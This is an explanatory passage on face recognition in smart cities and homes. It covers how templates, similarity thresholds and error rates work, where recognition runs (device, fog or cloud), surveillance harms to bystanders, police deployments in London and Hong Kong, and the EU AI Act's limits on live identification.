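# Face recognition in smart cities and smart homes: surveillance, privacy and the choice between device, fog and cloud

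## How face recognition works and where it can run

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to check or establish who someone is. Software turns each image into a list of numbers, called a face template, and measures how similar two templates are. Enrolment means storing a person's template for later comparison, and the stored templates that a system searches are called its gallery. Most people encounter face recognition when they unlock a phone, pass an airport checkpoint or ring a doorbell that announces them by name.

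In a smart city, the authorities and larger landlords run networked cameras and sensors in streets, stations and shared buildings. A smart home has networked devices that the household controls, such as a video doorbell, an indoor camera or a lock. Blocks of flats fall between the two, because a landlord runs the camera and the tenants have to walk past it. The operator is whoever decides to use a system, and the supplier is the company that makes the device or runs the recognition service.

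Current systems compute templates with deep neural networks, programs whose millions of internal settings come from training on example images. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes the earlier systems. In the 1960s a person had to mark the landmarks of each face by hand. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973. In the 1990s the Eigenfaces method described each face as a blend of standard face-like images, but it worked poorly when the light or the expression changed. *Face Recognition* (Sepas-Moghaddam, Pereira and Correia, 2019) sorted the methods into statistical, geometric, hand-crafted and learned families. Deep networks, which belong to the learned family, already led the field by then, and the other families are now mostly of historical interest.

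### From a camera frame to a template

Suppose a resident called Ana walks up to a camera over the street door of her block of flats. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) gives the amount of data at each step of face recognition in a typical current system.

The camera captures a frame of about two million pixel values. A detection program finds Ana's face in the frame and marks five landmarks on it. The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that her eyes, nose and mouth sit at standard positions in a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. The recognition network converts that square into a template of 512 numbers. The software compares this template with a stored one and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the software reports a match and the door opens.

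An error at one step in this chain affects the later steps. If Ana is looking down at her phone and the detection program misplaces a landmark, alignment distorts the image of her face, which makes the template less accurate.

Enrolment follows the same steps up to the template, usually after a check on image quality. Kim and colleagues note that systems store the template for comparison, and that some also keep the photograph so a person can review doubtful matches.

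The network learns to make useful templates by sorting training photographs by person. A template can be pictured as an arrow. Each person in the training set gets a reference arrow, and training measures the angle θ between each photograph's arrow and each reference arrow, rewarding small angles to the right person's and large angles to everyone else's. ArcFace, a widely used method from 2018, deliberately makes the sorting harder by replacing cos θ with cos(θ + m) for the right person, where m is a fixed margin. The network must therefore group each person's templates more tightly than sorting alone would require. Once trained, it can compute a template for Ana even though the training set had no photographs of her.

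The largest training set that Kim and colleagues compare has 42 million photographs of two million people, and the accuracy gains from more data level off at about that size. Developers gathered many such photographs from the web, often without the consent of the people in them. The resulting templates are hard to interpret because they mix age, expression, scars and everything else visible into one list of numbers, and nobody can readily identify which number represents the width of a nose.

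Da Hora argues that institutions treat the template as the authoritative version of a person and rank other ways of knowing that person below it. A porter may have known Ana for ten years, but the lock responds to the score. In da Hora's view, better accuracy cannot fix this, and institutions should abandon template-based identity altogether. Moving the computation from a data centre to the camera does not address this objection. Most other objections to face recognition concern errors, access to data or the uses of a match, and where the computation runs does make a difference to some of them.

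### Similarity, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two templates. For templates a and b with three numbers each, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of the arrow, √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²). The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out of the result. (MagFace, a 2021 method, puts the length to another use, as a measure of image quality.)

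Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones. Ana's enrolled template is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. On a clear morning, the camera produces (6, 2, 3), which has length 7. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 2 + 6 = 20, so the cosine similarity is 20 / (3 × 7), or about 0.95. The table adds three more faces and two possible thresholds.

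| Face at the door | Template | Score against Ana | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, clear morning | (6, 2, 3) | 0.95 | match | match |
| Ana at night, head turned | (3, 6, 2) | 0.76 | match | false non-match |
| Ana's sister | (2, 3, 6) | 0.90 | false match | no match |
| A stranger | (1, −2, 2) | 0.44 | no match | no match |

A false match pairs two different people, while a false non-match fails to pair two images of the same person. With the threshold at 0.70, the door opens for Ana's sister, which is a false match. At 0.93, it stays shut when Ana comes home at night, which is a false non-match. Both errors occur at 0.80. No threshold can separate all four faces correctly, because the sister's score is higher than that of Ana's own night picture.

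The invented numbers reflect two real difficulties. One person's face changes with light, pose, expression, age and glasses, while twins, relatives and some unrelated people look alike. A better model reduces the overlap between same-person and different-person scores, while the threshold only sets the dividing point within the overlap that remains.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of recognition software, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how to measure both errors. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. NIST adds that testers should pair people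 of similar age, sex and ethnicity when they measure false matches, so that a supplier can't make its rate look low by comparing old men with young women.

Developers choose the scale for their scores. Some run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance that two images show the same person. The right threshold can change even between versions of one product, so a landlord who installs a software update and keeps the old threshold may end up with a door that is stricter or laxer than before.

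Templates are specific to the model that made them, too. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared templates from different models and found that, without conversion, verification was no better than guessing. At a false match rate of 1%, templates converted with a simple mapping learnt from example data matched 96.66% of same-person pairs on LFW, a standard set of face photographs, and 64.20% on CFP, a harder set. Conversion is convenient for an operator who changes supplier and wants to keep an old gallery, but it also means that having a different model is only a modest obstacle to someone who wants to use the templates.

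### One door camera, four set-ups

The same camera over Ana's door can do four quite different jobs, depending on the software and the gallery behind it.

A camera that only performs detection reports that a face or a person is in view, and it needs no template or gallery to do so. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, a help page for its Nest home cameras, explains that after the householder turns recognition off, the camera still sends alerts that a person is there but does not try to name them.

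Verification is a one-to-one comparison. Ana claims an identity by tapping a key fob, and the software compares her face with the one template stored under her name.

Without the fob, the task becomes identification, a one-to-many comparison. The software has to compare the face at the door with every resident's template. It also has to compute a template for the courier, the visiting nurse and the child from next door, because only the comparison can show that they are not residents. A bystander is a person scanned in this way who neither installed the system nor enrolled in it.

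A watchlist search is identification against a gallery of people being sought. A landlord might enrol former tenants whom a court has barred from the building, and the camera raises an alert when one of them seems to appear. Almost nobody who passes is on the list, so almost every search should return no match. A search that returns the wrong name produces a false alert.

Kim and colleagues divide identification further into closed retrieval and open search. In closed retrieval, the person is certain to be in the gallery, so the software only has to rank the candidates. In open search, which a street door always requires, the person may not be in the gallery, so the software must be able to reject every candidate.

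The EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, uses related categories. It defines biometric verification as one-to-one and biometric identification as comparison with a database of individuals. It also singles out *remote* biometric identification, which works without people's active involvement and typically at a distance. Someone who walks past a watchlist camera is not actively involved, unlike Ana, who stops and looks into the lens to get in.

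The move from one comparison to many also changes the errors. For a person who is not enrolled, every template in the gallery is another chance of a false match. If f is the false match rate of one comparison and N the number of templates, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in 100,000, an impostor who taps Ana's stolen fob has a 0.001% chance of getting in. A stranger compared with a gallery of 300 residents has about a 0.3% chance of being matched, and an innocent passer-by compared with a watchlist of 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of setting off an alert. If 2,000 such people pass each day, that makes about 190 false alerts daily. Real comparisons are not independent (the sister is one reason), so the formula is only a guide, but it shows why a supplier's one-to-one figure is a poor guide to how a watchlist will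 perform. The more useful figure to ask for is the false positive identification rate, NIST's term for the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody anyway. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that miss them.

Which error matters more depends on the job. After a false non-match at Ana's door, she has to try again or call the porter, but a false match lets in a stranger. On a watchlist, a miss lets a barred person through, while a false match can get an innocent person evicted or detained. NIST distinguishes automated uses from police investigations after an event. Automated uses need a high threshold because nobody checks each result. In an investigation, the software may rank the most likely candidates for a human examiner without applying a threshold, in which case it returns candidates even when the right person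 is not in the gallery.

Face recognition can be very accurate. Kim and colleagues cite a NIST test in which the software missed 0.13% of enrolled people in a gallery of 12.4 million. That test compared visa photographs with border photographs, for which people generally face a camera and keep still. Scores on older benchmarks of good-quality photographs are near the maximum, and researchers have turned to the blurred, distant and badly lit faces found in many street-camera pictures, which remain difficult to recognize.

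A single threshold can also produce unequal error rates across groups of people. For one algorithm, NIST's slides report a false positive identification rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. Part of the gap arises because the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, which created more chances of a false match for the larger group. That group was only a little over three times as large, however, so most of the difference presumably arises because the algorithm is worse at telling East Asian women apart. NIST cautions that the figures do not carry over to other galleries. Operators can rarely fix the problem by adjusting the threshold, because systems usually cannot change it according to who is in the picture.

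### Device, fog and cloud

These steps can run on different computers. Device placement runs recognition on the camera, lock or phone itself. Fog placement uses a nearby shared computer, such as a hub in the home or a node that serves a neighbourhood. Cloud placement uses a remote data centre, usually the supplier's.

The terms "fog" and "cloud" come from general computing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance) defines the cloud as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can take up and release with little effort. In *Fog Computing Conceptual Model*, Iorga, Feldman and colleagues (2018) place fog nodes between end devices and these central services. A fog node may be a physical machine, such as a gateway or server, or a virtual one. In their account, a camera can use either the fog or the cloud without the other.

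The word "edge" causes more confusion. Iorga and colleagues use it only for the outermost layer, the end devices and their users. SecurityInfoWatch's *Real words or buzzwords?*, from the security trade press, likewise places cameras at the edge and the video servers that manage them in the fog. But Wang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Edge Computing and Deep Learning*, found no agreed definitions in the research literature and used "edge computing" for the whole set of techniques, including fog. In a brochure, "edge processing" may therefore refer to processing in the camera itself or on a server some streets away, so a buyer has to ask where it happens.

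A nearby fog node may still be under someone else's control. Iorga and colleagues define a private fog node as one that serves a single organisation, but it may belong to a third party or be located off the premises. A housing estate's "private" node might therefore be a machine that the camera supplier owns and administers.

A more serious complication is that recognition can be split across several places. Wang and colleagues describe systems that divide one task between end device, edge node and cloud, largely to balance delay against computing power. Face recognition divides naturally into capture, template computation, comparison and storage. Capture has to happen at the camera, but each of the other three can happen there, on a nearby node or in a data centre.

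How the steps are divided between the camera and other machines determines what travels over the network. A camera that only films sends whole frames, with their two million pixel values, including the background and everyone else in view. If it also detects and aligns the face, it can send just the small square that contains it. If it also computes the template, it can send just 512 numbers, about two kilobytes in a common number format. If it does the comparison as well, it need only send a name or a signal to open the door, but it must then store the gallery. The more of these steps the camera performs, the less of the scene it exposes. The person is still not anonymous, since a template is designed to single someone out, and a name with a time attached does so too.

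Apple's home system captures video on the device, recognises faces in the fog and stores reference data in the cloud. According to Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, a camera that detects motion sends its video over the local network to a home hub, another Apple device in the house. The hub decrypts the video, analyses it and identifies faces. The reference data, including people's names and images of their faces, is stored in Apple's iCloud under end-to-end encryption, so only the users' devices hold the keys and the storage provider cannot read the data. It is therefore accurate to say that the product recognises faces locally and also that it keeps face data in a data centre.

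Where Nest cameras store face data depends on the model. According to Google's help page, earlier models, set up in the Nest app, store it encrypted in the cloud, while newer ones, set up in the Google Home app, store it in the camera's own memory and use the cloud only for "cleanup". The same page states that the onn cameras sold by Walmart keep face data in the cloud. Cameras in one home also share a single library of faces, so that a new camera recognises people sooner. For cameras that store the library internally, this presumably means that face data leaves the camera that took the picture and is copied to the new one.

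Enrolment and later recognition can also run in different places. Google's Nest Hub Max, a home display with a camera, offered a feature called Face Match that recognised members of the household. Google told the technology site The Ambient, for its article *We took our privacy concerns to Google*, that the display stored the face model and did the matching itself every time. A spokesperson said that the recognition process "does not send any video or images to Google for processing". Google kept the photographs from enrolment in its cloud, and told users during set-up that the face model was also "temporarily processed at Google from time to time". These statements are consistent because the spokesperson was referring only to video and images sent during recognition, while the photographs were sent at enrolment and the face model is neither a video nor an image.

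## Establish who is scanned and what they stand to lose

A camera that stores face templates locally can scan exactly the same people as one that sends the templates to a data centre. It helps to know whom the camera scans and how a match affects them before asking where recognition runs.

### Four questions to ask of any camera

What people stand to lose from face recognition depends on who enrolled and whether they could have refused. It also depends on whom the camera scans without enrolling them, what happens after a match, and whether there is another way in for people who refuse or whom the software fails to recognise. These conditions differ a good deal between three common installations.

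| | Office or apartment door | Police watchlist camera | Doorbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enrolled | Staff or tenants, at the request of an employer or landlord | Nobody by choice; the police add the people they seek | The householder names family, friends and regular callers |
| Scanned without enrolling | Visitors, couriers, children | Nearly everyone who passes | Callers, and passers-by if the lens takes in the pavement |
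| What a match triggers | The door opens, and the system may log the entry | An officer checks the alert and may stop the person | A name appears on the householder's phone |
| Another way in | A key, fob, code or porter, if the operator keeps one | Another street, if there is one | Knocking, though the camera still sees the caller |

Whether people can refuse face recognition at a door depends largely on whether they have another way in. A tenant who can keep using a fob has a choice about enrolling, but if the landlord switches the fobs off, the tenant must enrol to get home. Willing users also need an alternative, because the software will sometimes wrongly refuse them. If 300 residents each come in twice a day and the software wrongly refuses 1% of attempts, there will be six refusals a day, some of them at night when no porter is on duty. Staff at an office door face the same problem,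 and may find it harder to refuse their employer.

A door camera scans fewer outsiders if it turns on only when someone taps a fob, rather than whenever a face comes near, because most people walking past don't trigger it.

The owner of a face-recognition doorbell can often enrol a friend by adding a name to a picture the camera has already taken, and the friend may never find out. A match has mild consequences, but it adds to a record of who visited and when. Some products keep this record on the supplier's servers.

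The best-known dispute over a face recognition door in rented housing took place at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised complex of about 700 flats in Brooklyn, New York. Tenants already used key fobs and walked past security cameras. In 2018 the landlord, Nelson Management, applied to the state housing regulator to install face recognition entry, which it presented as a security improvement. More than 130 tenants filed a formal objection in spring 2019. Most residents were Black, and the objectors pointed to research in which face analysis software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. They also objected to having to provide face scans to enter their own homes. The landlord dropped the plan in November 2019.

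Better software would have resolved only the first objection. The second was about having no other way in, and would have applied equally to a lock that matched faces entirely on the device.

### What cities have switched on

British police use the term live facial recognition (LFR) for checking the faces of people who pass a camera against a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police tested LFR with fixed cameras on Croydon's high street from October 2025 to March 2026. According to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, more than 470,000 people walked past during 24 operations, and officers made 173 arrests. The cameras were mounted on existing street furniture at both ends of the street and ran only while officers were present. The force created a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each operation and deleted it immediately afterwards.

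The arrests are the main part of the police case. Those arrested included a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years and a man wanted for rape, and 37 of the arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions. Ordinary patrols find such people only by luck or by going to an address. In an earlier south London operation, a camera on a van picked out a registered sex offender who was breaching a court order by being with a six-year-old girl.

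The Met also reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. This is weaker evidence, because a comparison with the previous year cannot show what would have happened without the cameras. The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes also implies that they ran for only about 100 hours in six months. When the civil liberties group behind Statewatch's *England* asked for information on the pilot, the Met said the information would be in an annual report due around October 2026.

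The Metropolitan Police decided to expand without waiting for that report. Its June 2026 plan, set out in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, was to have static cameras across the West End and Soho by December and to speed up the rollout across London from 2027. Officers would move the cameras as crime patterns shifted. The commissioner, Mark Rowley, put public support among Londoners at around 80%.

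Croydon produced one arrest for about every 2,700 passers-by, but other operations have found far fewer people for the number scanned. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for about every 18,800 scans, according to figures Statewatch takes from *The Guardian*. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that Britain's railway police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces at London stations without a single arrest that came directly from face recognition. Results depend largely on who is on the watchlist and whether they go to the place being scanned, so a good result on one high street is weak evidence of what to expect at a station a few miles away.

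Councils have begun to run such cameras too. Liberty Investigates used freedom of information requests to establish that North Tyneside has face recognition enabled on 193 cameras and Preston on 130 (*Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras*, 2026). Neither council consulted the public first. North Tyneside runs watchlists across all its cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Many of its cameras are in housing blocks, where the council wants to reduce anti-social behaviour, so a tenant there may pass a watchlist camera whenever they leave home.

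Preston said that it has a watchlist on only one camera, for people banned from the town hall. That camera is in the council's contact centre, where residents go for help with welfare and benefits. It is unclear from this answer what face recognition is for on the other 129 cameras. It may be used to search footage after an event, which needs no standing watchlist, but a resident would have to ask to find out. Councils' statements about face recognition are also not always reliable. Three other councils told the website Comparitech that they used it and later told Liberty Investigates that they did not.

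Hong Kong has gone much further. On 16 November 2026 the city switched on face recognition across its police camera network, according to the AFP report in Blick, *A Hong Kong, l’IA scrute désormais les visages dans l’espace public* (2026). That report counts more than 5,000 cameras installed since 2024 under the police programme SmartView. *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026), from the public broadcaster RTHK, gives about 11,000 in use at the end of 2025, because it also includes 6,000 installed by other government departments alongside the 5,000 installed by the police. The authorities plan to have 60,000 by 2028.

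Police credit the Hong Kong cameras with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases and more than 2,800 arrests. Those results came before face recognition went live across the network, so they support, at most, the case for ordinary cameras. *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports the force's assurances to a state-run newspaper that only a small number of trained officers may use face recognition, that a supervisor must approve each use, and that the system logs every operation. The police would also use face recognition to find missing people, such as children lost in crowds.

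For doors and doorbells, the operator's main argument for face recognition is convenience. Unlike a key, a face can't be lost or lent to a subtenant, and it works when both hands are full. A landlord can also remove a former tenant from the gallery without changing any locks. These advantages are real, but they go to the people who enrol, and visitors and passers-by get little from them.

### Four harms that need no error

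Software that never named the wrong person could still cause all four of the harms below.

People in a street can see one another, but most are strangers, and this anonymity protects someone walking into a clinic or a union office. Face recognition removes that protection for anyone in the gallery, so its effect on the public depends on the gallery's size. A police list of 600 people lets officers name very few passers-by, whereas a gallery of passport photographs would let them name a large share of the adults in the street. Moving the comparison onto the camera does not restore anonymity, because the alert carries the same name.

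Cross-camera search tracks a person by finding every place and time at which their face appeared on many cameras. Hong Kong's police have described something close to it. In RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025), an official explained that officers could enter the facial features of a suspect or a missing person and check whether any camera had captured them. Although one sighting at a station reveals little, months of sightings can show where someone sleeps and whom they visit.

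An operator can run such a search only on data it has kept. Cambridgeshire Police automatically delete the images and biometric data of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert, according to a local newsletter article, *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026). Hong Kong's police told Zhao's newspaper that they keep footage for up to 31 days and face recognition data for up to 180 days. Where matching happens also affects this harm. If each camera compares faces on board and discards those that don't match, there is no shared store of templates. But anyone who keeps the video can still run recognition on it later, so on-camera matching prevents tracking only if the footage is deleted too.

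When people hand over a photograph, the harm they find hardest to foresee is its reuse. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British police run more than 25,000 searches a month on the police national database, comparing pictures from sources such as social media and CCTV with over 19 million custody images. Police also search the passport and immigration databases. Someone who applies for a passport to go on holiday therefore also joins a gallery that police can search. Cameras can also be put to new uses. Lancashire Police can watch Preston council's live feeds during an investigation, and Hong Kong plans to connect its network to the systems in shopping malls.

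A lock that stores 300 face templates internally is harder to use for other purposes than a central database, because there is no central collection for a third party to request. But it is usually the operator who decides to put a system to a new use. Wherever the matching runs, a landlord who can update the stored templates remotely can add a list of people in rent arrears to a system that tenants accepted as a door key.

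Deterrence harms people who stay away from a place because a camera there might identify them. They may skip a lawful demonstration or put off a visit to the benefits office. In May 2026 the Met used live face recognition for the first time as part of policing a protest, the "Unite the Kingdom" march in London. At Atlantic Plaza Towers, the management sent some tenants letters containing stills from the existing cameras after they had gathered in the lobby to organise against the new entry system.

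How often people change their behaviour is difficult to measure. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, published a survey of 1,092 Londoners about live face recognition. More than half thought it was acceptable for police to use it, but 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police were using it. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and people often don't follow through on such intentions. The young respondents were also a small part of the sample.

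Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia measured behaviour, though under a different kind of surveillance. It tracked monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects for 32 months, before and after newspapers revealed in June 2013 that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Views fell abruptly by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and the longer-term trend also changed. Reading about terrorism is lawful, so the fall is consistent with surveillance deterring people from lawful activity. But view counts can't show why any one reader stayed away, other news may have shifted people's interests, and opening a web page is not much like walking down a street.

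Together, the survey and the Wikipedia study indicate that some deterrence is likely, but they give no basis for estimating how many people avoid a particular camera. Matching faces on the device probably does little to reduce that number, since a passer-by who sees a camera on a lamppost cannot tell where the matching happens.

### The position of bystanders

Bystanders have the least say over a camera, and almost everyone scanned by a watchlist camera is a bystander of no interest to its operators. According to Liberty Investigates, UK police scanned 8.6 million faces in one year, up from 4.7 million the year before.

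Bystanders can lose something even if the system deletes their templates within moments, though operators tend to say otherwise. Deletion prevents later tracking and reuse if it happens, but the system has still checked each person against a list, and bystanders have no way to confirm the deletion. A tenant can complain to a landlord and a customer can change a setting, but a courier at the same door has no account, no contract and often no idea which company made the camera.

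Bystanders protect themselves mainly by avoiding the camera. McMillan writes that people in Britain may generally turn away, take another route or cover their faces, and that doing so is not by itself grounds for arrest or a search. This works tolerably well when the camera is on a van parked on a high street with signs around it, but hardly at all in North Tyneside's housing blocks, where the camera may be between a resident and the front door, or in Preston's contact centre, which people visit because they need help.

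An operator can reduce the number of bystanders scanned more reliably than bystanders can avoid a camera. The operator can point a doorbell camera away from the pavement, wake a door camera only when someone taps a fob, or switch on a street camera only when officers are present to act on its alerts. These measures are available whether recognition runs on the device, in the fog or in the cloud.

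### How many false alerts to expect

Even an accurate watchlist camera will sometimes stop the wrong person, and it is hard to tell from published results how often this happens. In May and June 2026, Cambridgeshire Police ran two six-hour operations in Peterborough. McMillan reports 56,534 faces scanned, watchlists of 579 and 577 people, ten alerts and nine confirmed matches. *Facial recognition sting scans 34,000 faces in six hours* (Elworthy, 2026) covers the first operation, and *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (East Anglia Bylines, 2026) gives the same total, rounded. These are press accounts, not the force's own register.

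McMillan also reports that police recorded no confirmed false alerts, so the tenth alert was not necessarily false. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, because officers sometimes lose the person in the crowd or never establish who they are. If Cambridgeshire counts in the same way, its tenth alert may be unresolved.

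Suppose first that it was false. One false alert in 56,534 scans scales up to

1,000,000 / 56,534 ≈ 18 per million scans

A single false alert is a poor basis for estimating a rate, though. If false alerts are rare and independent, the number in a given operation follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With a true average of m false alerts per 56,534 scans, the chance of none is e^(−m) and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m). The usual 95% range for m runs from 0.025, where the chance of at least one false alert is 2.5%, to 5.57, where the chance of no more than one is 2.5%. The true rate could therefore lie anywhere from 0.4 to 99 false alerts per million scans.

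If the tenth alert was not false, the count and the best estimate are both zero, but the range still extends to 65 per million. The table applies the same method to other operations. Its Manchester row adds up six entries in the police register from 12 December 2025 to 9 January 2026. The Essex row comes from a supplier's announcement, reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

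| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Rate per million | 95% range per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterborough, if the tenth alert was false | 56,534 | 1 | 18 | 0.4 to 99 |
| Peterborough, if it was not | 56,534 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 65 |
| Manchester, six operations | 116,308 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 32 |
| Essex, since April 2026 | 353,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| Croydon | 470,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 to 12 |
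| London stations | 500,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 to 11 |

All the ranges overlap, so these results don't show that Peterborough's system was worse than Croydon's. False alerts are also not fully independent, because someone who closely resembles a wanted person and commutes past the camera could trigger one every morning.

Laboratory tests suggest higher false alert rates. Biometric Update reports that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Essex software with a watchlist of 18,000 images and found a false positive identification rate of 0.017%, or one in about 5,700. At that rate, Essex's 353,000 scans should have produced about 62 false alerts instead of none. A shorter watchlist would account for much of the gap, since cutting the list from 18,000 images to 1,000 would reduce false alerts roughly in proportion, from 175 per million to about 10. Norfolk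 Constabulary cites a similar laboratory figure of less than one in 100,000 for a list of 1,000 people. The recorded rate would be lower still if the threshold were higher, or if the register left out mistakes that an officer noticed on screen before approaching anyone.

The estimated number of false alerts nationally depends heavily on which rate is used. For the 8.6 million faces that UK police scanned in a year, Croydon's rate implies about 18 false alerts, Peterborough's about 150, and the laboratory rate with the long watchlist about 1,500.

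Even when the false alert rate is low, most alerts can be wrong if few wanted people pass the camera. In the NPL test, the software picked out 89% of the people on the list. At that rate, in a crowd of a million with 200 wanted people and 18 false alerts, it would find 178 of the wanted people, and about 9% of its alerts would be wrong. With only two wanted people, it would find one or two, and about nine in ten alerts would be wrong. The railway trial, whose false alert rate was about as low as Croydon's, came out close to this second case. By June 2026 the police had scanned over 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a page by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

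The harm from a false alert depends on how people respond to it. The Met says that officers in Croydon quickly recognised the mistake and let the person go, and that no one has ever been arrested because of a false alert from the technology. The outcome was worse at a London supermarket in August 2026, when a man was wrongly accused of shoplifting. Sainsbury's then paused face recognition in the store. Operators that act on alerts without having a trained person check them should expect more cases like his.

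Correct alerts can also lead to needless stops. Greater Manchester Police confirmed 52 matches in the six operations above. Officers made arrests after 14, dealt with 25 in some other way and took no action on the remaining 13. The register does not give the reasons, but a quarter of the confirmed matches apparently served no purpose.

### Who bears the errors

An overall rate can hide large differences between groups, as NIST's comparison of East Asian and Eastern European women showed. The newest British evidence on the systems that police use in the street is more reassuring, but not entirely so. Essex Police (2026) summarise two studies of their software, one by the NPL and one from Cambridge. Both found that it was better at identifying Black men on the watchlist than any other group, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study. The NPL found no statistically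 significant bias in correct or false identifications at threshold settings of 55, 60 and 65.

A higher rate of correct identification for Black men means that a wanted Black man is more likely to be caught than a white man wanted for the same offence. The watchlist can add a second imbalance, because a group with more people on the list faces more false matches, as in NIST's gallery.

"No statistically significant difference" is also a weaker finding than "no difference", especially when errors are rare. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of Croydon's 470,000 passers-by. At two false alerts per million scans, its 47,000 scans would produce about 0.1 false alerts on average. Even if the software had ten times the false alert rate for that group, the average would be only about one. The pilot's single false alert therefore can't show whether the system is fair, and a supplier can't prove fairness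 with a clean street record. A buyer should ask for laboratory false positive rates by age, sex and ethnicity, at the threshold and watchlist size the operator will use.

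## Check whether the scanning is lawful

Whether an operator may lawfully compute a face template depends on who runs the camera, where it points and what the software does with each face. Keeping the template on the camera does not make computing it lawful, so these points need settling before anyone decides where to store the data.

### Four checks

The first thing to check is who operates the camera, because police forces, councils, companies and householders are subject to different rules even when they buy the same one. In the EU, police follow the AI Act and a data protection directive written for law enforcement. A landlord follows the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while a householder may be exempt from it. The main Illinois statute covers private parties but not government agencies.

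The next question is whether the public can enter the space. The AI Act defines a publicly accessible space as any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. A shopping centre counts, but an office floor reserved for staff does not. The locked lobby of Ana's building probably doesn't count either, but the pavement outside does, and a camera over the street door may capture both.

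The third check is whether the system verifies or identifies people. European law is more lenient about verification, such as when Ana taps her fob before the camera scans her face. If the camera identifies people, the operator also needs a legal ground for scanning the courier behind her.

Finally, the operator should list everyone whose consent matters, which includes everyone whose template the software computes, not just those who enrol. If any of them have no realistic way to agree, the operator has to find another legal ground or stop the camera from scanning them.

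### The EU's ban on live police identification

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police, and anyone acting on their behalf, from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few moments before matching the images.

Police may use such a system only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

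- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

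The member state must also have passed a law that allows use for one of these purposes, and it may set stricter limits or allow no use at all. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the particular people they are looking for.

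London's Croydon pilot would have been hard to fit within these limits. It used a general list of wanted people, which is much broader than a search for one named murder suspect, and some of its arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions.

The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. The Act classes systems for such searches as high-risk, and police using them to look for a particular suspect must seek approval within 48 hours, unless they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly tied to the crime. The ban also does not cover a shop or landlord that runs a watchlist for its own purposes, but the GDPR does. A separate ban prohibits anyone from building a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV.

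Verification falls outside the Act's category of remote identification. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, give unlocking a device and entering secure premises as examples of verification. A door that checks Ana's face after she taps her fob is therefore well outside the ban. A door that recognises her without a fob is harder to classify, because she takes part actively but the people walking past behind her do not. Using a fob or a button to turn on the camera largely avoids this problem.

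In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act and the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI Act proposal would postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as biometrics from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, but keep the ban on live police identification. The GDPR proposal would permit biometric verification where the person has sole control of the biometric data or of the means of checking it, as with a template stored on their own phone. Neither proposal would allow a landlord to identify strangers. The two proposals went to the legislature separately, so an operator should check the current text of each law to see which changes have been adopted and when they apply.

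### The GDPR and the household exemption

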